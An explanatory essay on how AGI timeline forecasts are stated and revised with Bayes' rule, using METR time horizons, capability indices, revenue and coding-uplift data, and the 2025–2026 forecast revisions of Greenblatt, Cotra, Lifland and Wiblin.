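# Revising AGI timelines on mixed evidence, and tracking the revisions across a community

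## What an AGI timeline states and how evidence revises it

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, where AGI loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Company executives, academic researchers and contributors to prediction websites all make such forecasts, which differ widely. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation that follows AI closely, reports that some company leaders expect AGI within two to five years, while the median answer in a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Every group in the review had shortened its estimates over several years, but forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus lengthened theirs by about two years in the year to February 2026.

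Forecasters who work on AGI usually use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution, though in everyday talk it means a single year. The distribution gives the chance that AI will have reached some stated level by each future date. These chances form a cumulative curve that never falls, because a milestone once reached stays reached. In that February count, the Metaculus forecasters gave two points on such a curve, 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) set out forecasts in August 2026 for AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would take over coding (in a sense defined below) by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035.

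### Mode, median and mean

Suppose an invented forecaster holds this curve for some milestone:

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% |
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2029 | 40% |
| 2030 | 52% |
| 2035 | 72% |
| 2050 | 90% |
| 2100 | 100% |

The curve rises fastest in 2028, by 17 percentage points, so 2028 is the mode, or most likely year. The median is late 2030, when the curve crosses 50%. The mean is the average of all the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities, and is about 2037 if we place each block of probability at the midpoint of the years it covers. All three summarize the same belief, even though the mode and the mean are nine years apart.

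The mode, median and mean also measure different things. A headline can easily turn the forecaster's "most likely in 2028" into "probably by 2028", which at least doubles the one-in-four chance she gives AGI of arriving by that date. The mean can make AGI seem too distant, because small probabilities of late dates affect it strongly. The 10% she assigns to the second half of the century accounts for about half the distance between 2027 and her mean, and if she assigned even 1% to "never", the mean would not be finite. Her median would hardly move, which is a good reason to quote medians. But a median also leaves out a lot. A forecaster with the same median but only a 2% chance of AGI by 2028 would plan the next two years quite differently.

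Real timelines tend to have this long right tail. One reason AI Futures Project gives for the tail in its own timeline is that it expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time. A capability shortfall that would take months to make up this decade could therefore take years to make up in the next.

### The milestone

A curve is meaningful only if its milestone is stated, and "AGI" can refer to several milestones. The least demanding of those that matter here is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), at the far end of the same group's scale, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses "AGI" to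 mean TED-AI when it plots its past forecasts.

Full automation of AI research and development lies between the two. It includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results as well as writing code. The closest term in the group's vocabulary is Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, a company has an SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

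The surveys of researchers use another milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These tasks include manual work, which TED-AI leaves out.

So one forecaster's 2028 date and another's 2047 date may not conflict, because they may refer to different milestones. Some comparisons are still possible because the harder milestones roughly include the easier ones. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can presumably code, so a consistent forecaster cannot think TED-AI by 2030 is more likely than AC by 2030. If one person's TED-AI median comes before another's AC median, the two disagree, but if it comes after, they may or may not.

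Survey respondents don't always respect this nesting. 80,000 Hours notes that the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, although that job is surely among the "tasks". Respondents gave a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079. They may have been thinking of jobs like the priesthood, which people might keep even if machines could do them, or, as 80,000 Hours suggests, they may not have thought very hard about the questions. Either way, wording alone can shift an answer by decades, which is a reason to put less trust in the survey's exact years.

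Timelines that use the same label may forecast different things. The Metaculus definition of AGI requires robotic skills but, as 80,000 Hours complains, not the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it had previously been unclear about whether it was allowing for a government slowdown. Someone who expects such a slowdown could accept every technical claim the group makes and still have a later median.

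A disagreement is easy to see when forecasts share the same milestone and conditions. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would likely arrive during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

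Evidence revises a timeline through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3: one chance for, three against. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior is the forecaster's probability before she sees the evidence, and the posterior is her probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

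The invented forecaster gives a 25% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028. A new model then does well on a hard test. She judges that such a result had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the milestone will arrive by that date, and a 30% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises her odds from 1:3 to 2:3, or a probability of 40%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 possible worlds, 25 have early arrival, and 15 of those show the result. The other 75 have late arrival, and 22.5 of those show it. Early arrival therefore accounts for 15 of the 37.5 worlds with the result, or 40%.

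The calculation doesn't include how impressive the result looks. If she had thought the result 90% likely in both kinds of world, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her estimate would stay at 25%. A ratio of one half would lower it to 14%. The size of the change also depends on the starting estimate, since a ratio of 2 raises 5% to under 10% but raises 50% to 67%.

The rest of the curve has to move as well. If she treats all dates up to the end of 2028 alike, and all later dates alike, she doubles the weight on the early ones and rescales everything to add up to 100%. Her chance by the end of 2029 rises from 40% to 52%, and by the end of 2035 from 72% to about 78%. Her median moves one year earlier, from 2030 to 2029, and her mean moves about two years earlier, to 2035. Her mode, the most likely year, stays at 2028, so someone who tracked only that would miss the revision.

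A second result with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise her probability from 40% to 57%, but only if it is independent of the first. If two benchmarks rise for the same reason, together they justify less than two doublings of her odds.

### The main indicators

The likelihood ratio is the hard part, and forecasters estimate it from a few measured quantities. The best known is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed. It fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time people took, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The length at 80% success is far shorter. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The confidence interval for the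 50% figure is 5 to 61 hours.

METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, but some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

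The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The index and AI companies' in-house variants do not all show the same trend. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported that OpenAI's internal version had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, somewhat faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch's own index since late 2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's variant grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

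AI company revenue measures what customers will pay for, so it is hard to inflate by optimising for a narrow benchmark. AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. But revenue also depends on factors other than capability, namely profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. It bears most directly on the Automated Coder, and its measured values vary widely. In a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI tools, although the developers believed the tools were making them faster. A later METR study put the speedup at 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing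 to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4 times.

Those gaps matter because AI Futures Project calculates a date from uplift. In its simple model, uplift minus one (the part due to AI) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. Starting from the Anthropic survey's uplift of 4 instead gives autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030.

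Companies have begun to publish how well AI does their own staff's work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that these results could differ from benchmark results because workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, their goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work is any good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

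In these data, progress is fast but the level is low. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in AI's favour for impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR's chart shows 4 hours at the same success rate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times quicker. Naam thinks the gap is too large to be explained by that difference, and he considers the workplace figures a better guide to the real world. METR's latest tests give him some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended work. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially,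 but AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review.

Naam concluded that the charts used to support the short timelines are wrong. In the same month, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the automation of AI research forward into 2027, based mainly on METR's findings at Anthropic.

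## How prior expectations decide what counts as a surprise

Naam and Lifland mostly relied on different data. But two forecasters can also rightly revise in opposite directions from the same figure, because each compares it with what they had expected. The public also judges new models against its expectations. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that people saw GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a massive flop even though it was right on the existing trend in capabilities.

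### Surprise and diagnostic value

Before a result comes in, a forecaster has some idea of what it might be. Her probabilities for the possible results make up what statisticians call a predictive distribution, and a result surprises her to the extent that she gave it a low probability. That probability is an average of what her hypotheses imply, weighted by how much she believes each one:

$$P(E)=P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)$$

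The hypothetical forecaster from the previous section gave early arrival of AGI a 25% chance. She thought a strong test result was 60% likely if AGI would arrive early and 30% likely if it would arrive late. Her overall probability of a strong result was therefore 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 37.5%, so the result only mildly surprised her.

Now suppose an obscure company briefly tops a well-known leaderboard. She thought this had a 3% chance of happening, whether AGI was near or far. It surprises her much more than the test result did, because surprise depends on the average of the two likelihoods. Her timeline should still stay where it is, because diagnostic value depends on the likelihood ratio, which is 1.

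A critic of METR's time horizon graph, replying to a reader at the AI news site Transformer, claimed that the proper update on it "is zero", while allowing that it contained some signal. Someone who agrees with the zero update can find a new point on the graph very surprising and still not change their timeline.

How surprising a result is limits how far it can move a probability. No likelihood can exceed 1, so $P(H\mid E)$ can't exceed $P(H)/P(E)$. If our forecaster thought a result was 90% likely, seeing it can raise her 25% to at most 28% or lower it to about 17%, so any larger revision would be an arithmetic mistake.

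An unsurprising result can still be informative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI progress will soon slow sharply, a 50% chance that it will stay on trend and a 25% chance that it will soon speed up sharply. The next reading of an indicator lands on the trend line. She thought this was 80% likely if progress stays on trend and 10% likely in each of the other cases, which makes it 45% likely overall, so she is hardly surprised. Yet her probability of a slowdown falls from 25% to under 6%, and so does her probability of a speed-up. Her median AGI date may barely move, but she now considers both very early and very late arrival less likely.

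The predictive distribution also has to include measurement error. METR's time-horizon estimates have become less certain as AI models master the hardest tasks in its collection. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in METR's statistical model. Correcting it lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. A forecaster who had shortened her timeline because a new model's horizon was 20% above her expectation might have been reacting to the mistake.

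### Greenblatt's two revisions

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, lengthened his AGI timeline even though AI had improved faster than usual over the past year. At the start of the year, he had thought that progress might be very fast, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and because some very large training runs might pay off. He explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August.

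He saw a horizon that had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. This was roughly 50% faster than the historical pace, though he noted that a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model might explain it. The pace was still well short of the fast scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also found slower progress than in the scenario *AI 2027*, at about 65% of its pace on quantitative measures.

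Greenblatt's milestone was full automation of AI research and development. He lowered his probability that it would arrive by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the probability for the years in between:

| Full automation of AI R&D arrives | View at the start of 2025 | View in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
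| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

Both of the probabilities he published fell, but his probability that AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2032 rose by five points, half of the ten he took from earlier dates.

The direction of each change follows from his expectations. Automation before 2029 had depended heavily on very fast progress, and that hadn't happened. He thought AI would probably need to manage month-long tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028. That would require the length of tasks AI could manage to double every 96 days on average. He expected it to double every 170 days, and gave the faster pace only about a 25% chance. Even then, he thought it would probably take substantially more than another year to automate research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months after that to automate the rest of AI R&D.

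He also took 2025 as evidence that fairly fast progress would continue and that AI had not begun to level off soon after GPT-4. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033 on that basis, but thought the missing burst of progress outweighed it. If he had distributed the ten points in proportion to his earlier beliefs, the years from 2029 to 2032 would have risen to about 28%. He put them at 30%, which fits his reasoning, but a two-point difference between such round figures could easily be an accident.

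By April 2026 Greenblatt had moved back toward shorter timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15% by the start of 2029, which is effectively the same date. In a footnote, he gave perhaps 26% to full automation, meaning that progress would slow by only about 5% if a company fired all its human researchers. The 30% was for "parity", a weaker milestone at which a company would do better to fire them all than to go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing the 15% with the 30% therefore overstates the revision, because it implies that his odds of full automation rose by a factor of 2.4, when they only doubled.

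Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did significantly better than he had expected. He didn't think this justified much of a revision by itself, since some models will always be larger jumps than others. But Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again, even though he had already raised them after Opus 4.5. This second surprise suggested that the centre of his predictive distribution was too low, whereas the first could easily have come from its spread.

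Greenblatt's largest error concerned software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times its horizon on METR's tasks. He now thought the factor was about 20, and that well over 100 was plausible. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. In his trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two very large software projects.

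He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster, partly because of these results. He also expected companies to train models with much more computing power, and thought better supporting software would get more out of AI on very large tasks.

The fivefold forecast error only doubled Greenblatt's odds because most AI research isn't made up of tasks like these. Checking a result often takes an expensive experiment, and choosing the experiment takes judgement, which he thought AI lacked and was acquiring slowly. When he gave AI a hard research problem, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. So the software results, though a great surprise about software, were a smaller one about automating AI research.

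Greenblatt had expected that at some point each doubling of the time horizon would become easier than the last. On the easily checked tasks this seemed to have happened already, at a somewhat lower level of capability than his median forecast for it. This was one of his reasons for shortening his timeline, and he pointed out that he would have shortened it even if the change had come exactly at his median. Much of his probability of late arrival came from the chance that one thing or another would go far more slowly than he expected, and seeing one of them go as expected removes some of that chance.

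These figures are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. Greenblatt called his probabilities unstable, and he had moved moderately towards longer timelines in the week before he published, just from thinking more about the question.

### How one result can raise one forecast and lower another

Lifland thought the same evidence should affect people's forecasts differently depending on where they started. In spring 2025, METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, with signs that the latest models were improving faster. Lifland responded in a comment under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay about the study. His colleague Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and Lifland thought he was right to lower it a bit. Lifland thought his own estimate should stay at about 20–25%, and that people at 10% or less should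 probably raise theirs.

A calculation elsewhere in the thread helps explain why even a fast trend could disappoint someone at 50%. OpenAI's o3 then had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Reaching a month of work would take nearly seven more doublings, or about two years if the horizon doubles every three and a half months. If getting from month-long coding tasks to AGI takes another two years, AGI arrives in 2029. But someone who had expected AI to stall would find the same trend alarmingly fast. Lifland was echoing an earlier comment, which made the general point that readers who would have moved their timelines later if METR had projected 20 years to month-long tasks must move them earlier if it projects 5 years, unless they had expected even faster progress.

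In the simplest version of Bayes' rule, the same result can move people's probabilities by different amounts but not in opposite directions. Suppose there are only two hypotheses: AGI arrives by 2027, or it arrives later. If everyone agrees how likely METR's result was under each, they all have the same likelihood ratio. If that ratio is above 1, all of them must raise their probability of AGI by 2027, and if it is below 1, all of them must lower it.

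They can if there are three hypotheses about how fast AI is progressing. The numbers here are invented:

| Rate of progress | Chance of AGI by 2027 at this rate | Chance of the observed result at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 20% |
| Steady | 20% | 60% |
| Very fast | 90% | 30% |

Three forecasters accept everything in this table and disagree only about which rate is the true one. The bullish forecaster gives the three rates probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Her initial probability of AGI by 2027 is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 51%. When she sees the result, she multiplies each of her three probabilities by the chance of the result at that rate, which gives 0.04, 0.18 and 0.15. These add up to 0.37, so she divides by 0.37 to get her new probabilities, which are 11%, 49% and 41%. Her probability of AGI by 2027 is now 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.41 × 0.9, or about 46%. The same steps for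 the other two give:

| Forecaster | Slow, steady, very fast | Chance she gave the result | AGI by 2027, before | AGI by 2027, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish | 20%, 30%, 50% | 37% | 51% | 46% |
| Moderate | 45%, 40%, 15% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Sceptical | 85%, 12%, 3% | 25% | 5% | 9% |

This is Lifland's pattern. All three forecasters now put more weight on steady progress. The bullish forecaster takes about half of the added weight from very fast progress, the only rate at which AGI by 2027 is likely, so this forecaster's probability of AGI by 2027 falls. The sceptic takes all of it from slow progress, so the sceptic's probability rises. The moderate forecaster takes some from both very fast and slow progress, so her probability hardly changes. She and the bullish forecaster were almost equally surprised, but their probabilities moved in opposite directions.

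The forecasters still follow Bayes' rule in its odds form. They agree on how likely the result is at each rate, but disagree on how likely it is if AGI arrives by 2027, because that depends on which rates they think would produce AGI by then. Their likelihood ratios for AGI by 2027 are 0.83 for the bullish forecaster, 1.13 for the moderate and 1.83 for the sceptic.

Writing $A$ for AGI by 2027 and $r$ for the rate, and assuming that the result tells us about AGI only through the rate, we can calculate the change for anyone:

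$$P(A\mid E)-P(A)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(P(A\mid r),\,P(E\mid r)\big)}{P(E)}$$

Each forecaster calculates the covariance with her own probabilities for the rates, and it is positive if the rates that make AGI likely also tend to make the result likely. Forecasters can therefore revise in opposite directions only on certain kinds of evidence. They can in the example because the result is more likely at the middle rate than at either extreme. Suppose the result had instead been a large jump in capability, with a 10% chance at the slow rate, 30% at the steady rate and 80% at the very fast rate. The bullish forecaster would then raise her probability of AGI from 51% to 74%, the moderate from 21.5% to 46% and the sceptic from 5% to 20%. With these likelihoods, no beliefs about the three rates could justify a downward revision.

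### When rational people move further apart

The psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) studied the general form of this problem in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. They use the term contrary updating for cases where two people see the same data and change their beliefs in opposite directions. This is convergence if they move towards each other, as in Lifland's example, and divergence if they move apart. The paper shows that any arrangement of variables that permits either one also permits the other, which contradicts the conventional view that convergence is sometimes rational but divergence never is. Both are impossible with two hypotheses and shared likelihoods, but both can happen once a further variable affects the data by a route that doesn't run through the hypothesis.

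In the AGI example, the further variable is the rate of progress, which affects both the arrival date and the indicator. It needs at least three values, because contrary updating is impossible in this arrangement with only two. According to the 2014 paper, the same three psychologists had already shown this in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*.

The bullish forecaster and the sceptic can therefore diverge as well. Suppose one indicator points to very fast progress and another to slow progress. This combination might have a 40% chance of appearing under either very fast or slow progress, where one indicator is right, but only a 10% chance under steady progress, where both are wrong. The bullish forecaster's probability then rises from 51% to 60%, while the sceptic's falls from 5% to under 4%, because each treats the indicator she didn't expect as the misleading one.

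To test how unusual their own examples were, Jern and colleagues generated random probabilities for the arrangements that allow contrary updating. Between about 5% and 12% of the trials produced divergence. They also reinterpreted a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and each side became more convinced of its own view. Psychologists have often cited this result as proof of irrationality. But a participant who thought that researchers' biases affect what they find, and that most experts disagreed with her, could have become more convinced by following Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues didn't claim that the participants had actually reasoned this way.

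To find out whether people do, they ran an experiment that controlled prior beliefs by telling 417 participants how common each of four diseases was. The participants judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. Combined with the disease frequencies, these results should have made a rational person more confident in the original judgement in one condition and less confident in another.

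Among participants who had to choose which test was right, 43% became more certain in the first condition, against 22% in a control group. In the second, 63% became less certain, against 39% in the control group. But when participants in the first condition didn't have to choose between the tests, they most often became less certain, which was the wrong direction. People seem to respond to their prior expectations roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but with many exceptions, so we can't assume that two forecasters whose forecasts diverge are both reasoning well.

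On the standard Bayesian assumptions, differing priors can't make polarization rational if people can predict it. Dorst makes this point in *Rational Polarization*, but he rejects those assumptions and thinks predictable polarization can be rational. Someone who accepts the assumptions can defend a revision by appealing to her prior, but she can't defend expecting, before the evidence arrives, that it will push her in a particular direction.

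### Writing the expectations down

If the right response to a result depends on the prior, a forecaster can justify almost any revision afterwards. She can say the result showed faster progress than she expected if she wants a shorter timeline, or slower progress if she wants a longer one. Nobody can check what she expected, and she may sincerely misremember it. Writing her expectations down in advance prevents most of this. The bullish forecaster in the example recorded her beliefs about the three rates and the chance of the result at each, so she has to lower her estimate to 46%. If she raises it instead, she must say which of her numbers she no longer accepts.

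Forecasters need to write down what they expect the indicator to do, as well as their headline probability. Suppose two people both put the probability of AGI by 2027 at 21.5%. One gives slow, steady and very fast progress probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5%. The other, who thinks AI will either take off or stall, gives them 73%, 4% and 23%. After seeing the result in the example, the first stays at about 21% and the second rises to 28%. Lifland's rule, which sorts people by their headline probability, is therefore only a rough guide.

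Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, recorded expectations of this kind in January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast for the longest such horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these forecasts were much too conservative.

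METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was below even Cotra's 20th percentile, but her forecast was for December. If we assume steady doubling from November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, her median implies a horizon of about 7 hours at the release of Opus 4.6, and her 80th percentile implies less than 8. So the estimate was a clear surprise by the standard of her own recorded forecast. It was also very uncertain. METR had first estimated 14.5 hours, before it corrected its model, and the wide confidence interval around the new estimate includes everything she had expected. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but gave weight to the individual tasks, including 19 that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least once, and four on every attempt.

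She had written down her reasoning as well as her numbers, so she could also see where the numbers had come from. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and then raised that a little. The faster trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, and the trend in 2025 alone about 54. Her 80th percentile was therefore lower than what she would have got by extending the recent trend. Some of her surprise was due to a poor forecast, and she concluded that her median, and especially her 80th percentile, should have been higher. Part of the right response to a surprise like this is to fix the forecasting method.

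She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. But her probability that AI would fully automate AI R&D in 2026 was 10%, the same as in January. Other forecasters had since told her that this was rather high, but after the large surprise of Opus 4.6's time horizon, it seemed about right to her again. She still thought that AI research needs judgement and creativity, which AI lacked and software tasks don't test well.

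Expectations can be hard to score even when they are written down. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. When AI proved dozens of obscure theorems later in the year, she decided this prediction had clearly failed. But when she scored ten of her forecasts five months early in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

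## Weighing indicators that disagree

Cotra scored her forecasts one at a time, but to revise a timeline a forecaster has to combine all the evidence, and in 2026 the evidence was mixed. In a review he recorded on 3 July, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, found five reasons to expect AGI sooner and one to expect it later. He thought a result in mathematics was ambiguous, and METR's time horizon had grown about as fast as he expected. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year. In January he had thought that fully automated AI research would begin to look plausible in 2029 or 2030, and by July he had moved that date to 2028.

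### Wiblin's eight items

In October 2025, most people found AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, too unreliable to use. In December, tens of thousands of programmers discovered they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to work alone on a substantial project. Wiblin would have guessed this was about another year away. Sceptics had argued that agents would first need some missing ability, such as continual learning (learning from experience after training ends). As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on these abilities. Companies had used more data and computing power, and the agents had started to work. So this evidence counts most against timelines that were long because those abilities were missing.

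Revenue also grew faster than almost anyone had expected. Anthropic's grew at an annualised 8,400% over five and a half months and reached a yearly rate of $47 billion in May. At that pace it would equal current world GDP in early 2028, so nobody should extrapolate it very far. Wiblin cared more about what the revenue implied for usefulness. Anthropic was probably charging more than twice what its answers cost to produce. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, even though much better chips were available.

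Anthropic also reported that AI was speeding up the company's work. Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged, and each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Wiblin treated this as evidence for earlier AGI, but with reservations, because coding is only one part of AI research. Anthropic had also tested research judgement. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better direction 64% of the time when the company's researchers thought they had taken a wrong one, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. AI judged which direction was better.

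On Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, Mythos represented six months of progress in three. Its successor two months later was back on the old trend. Wiblin concluded that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model ahead of schedule, which moved capabilities forward by three months without speeding up later progress.

METR's November investigation at Anthropic superseded his reading of both the speedup and the Mythos jump. METR's figure of 1.9 times faster growth since October 2025 included scores for unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models' scores alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models' scores rule that out. A mixture of a jump and faster growth remains possible, since dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63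 times as fast as before.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI but called that number very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. An acceleration caused by spending would end when spending levelled off, but one caused by AI could reinforce itself. Both of Wiblin's Anthropic items now point more strongly towards early AGI than they did in July, and how much more strongly depends largely on the cause.

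Wiblin's fifth reason for a shorter timeline was that he withdrew an earlier worry about cost. In January he had suggested that over half of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models think for longer about each question, which would eventually make AI more expensive than people. Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, AI still cost around 3% as much as a person as the tasks grew longer.

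That figure may not hold for open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison of what people and AI must spend to get the same improvement. In a contest to train a language model as fast as possible, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models the same job, and even the best was cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. Companies are willing to pay a lot anyway. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October.

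METR's time horizon had doubled every four months, as Wiblin expected, so it didn't change his timeline. The horizon has stayed near that trend since. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in METR's new set that take people about a work week. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would give about 40 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. But METR changed its tasks in between, so the close match may be partly luck.

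Mathematics has changed the most since the review. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Wiblin found this hard to interpret. He expected AI to be good at mathematics, and was slightly surprised that it hadn't achieved more. OpenAI also hadn't disclosed how much computing power it had used on other open problems to get this one success.

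In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis by late November, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. More proofs followed, some from Google. If this account is right, Wiblin's surprise at how little AI had done in mathematics is out of date.

His timeline need not get much shorter, because he had already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so for him the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He said he would revise his timeline in response to sudden flashes of insight, because companies don't train for them directly and they might carry over to AI research. A forecaster who thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need such insight should revise much more than one who thought patient work with known methods might be enough.

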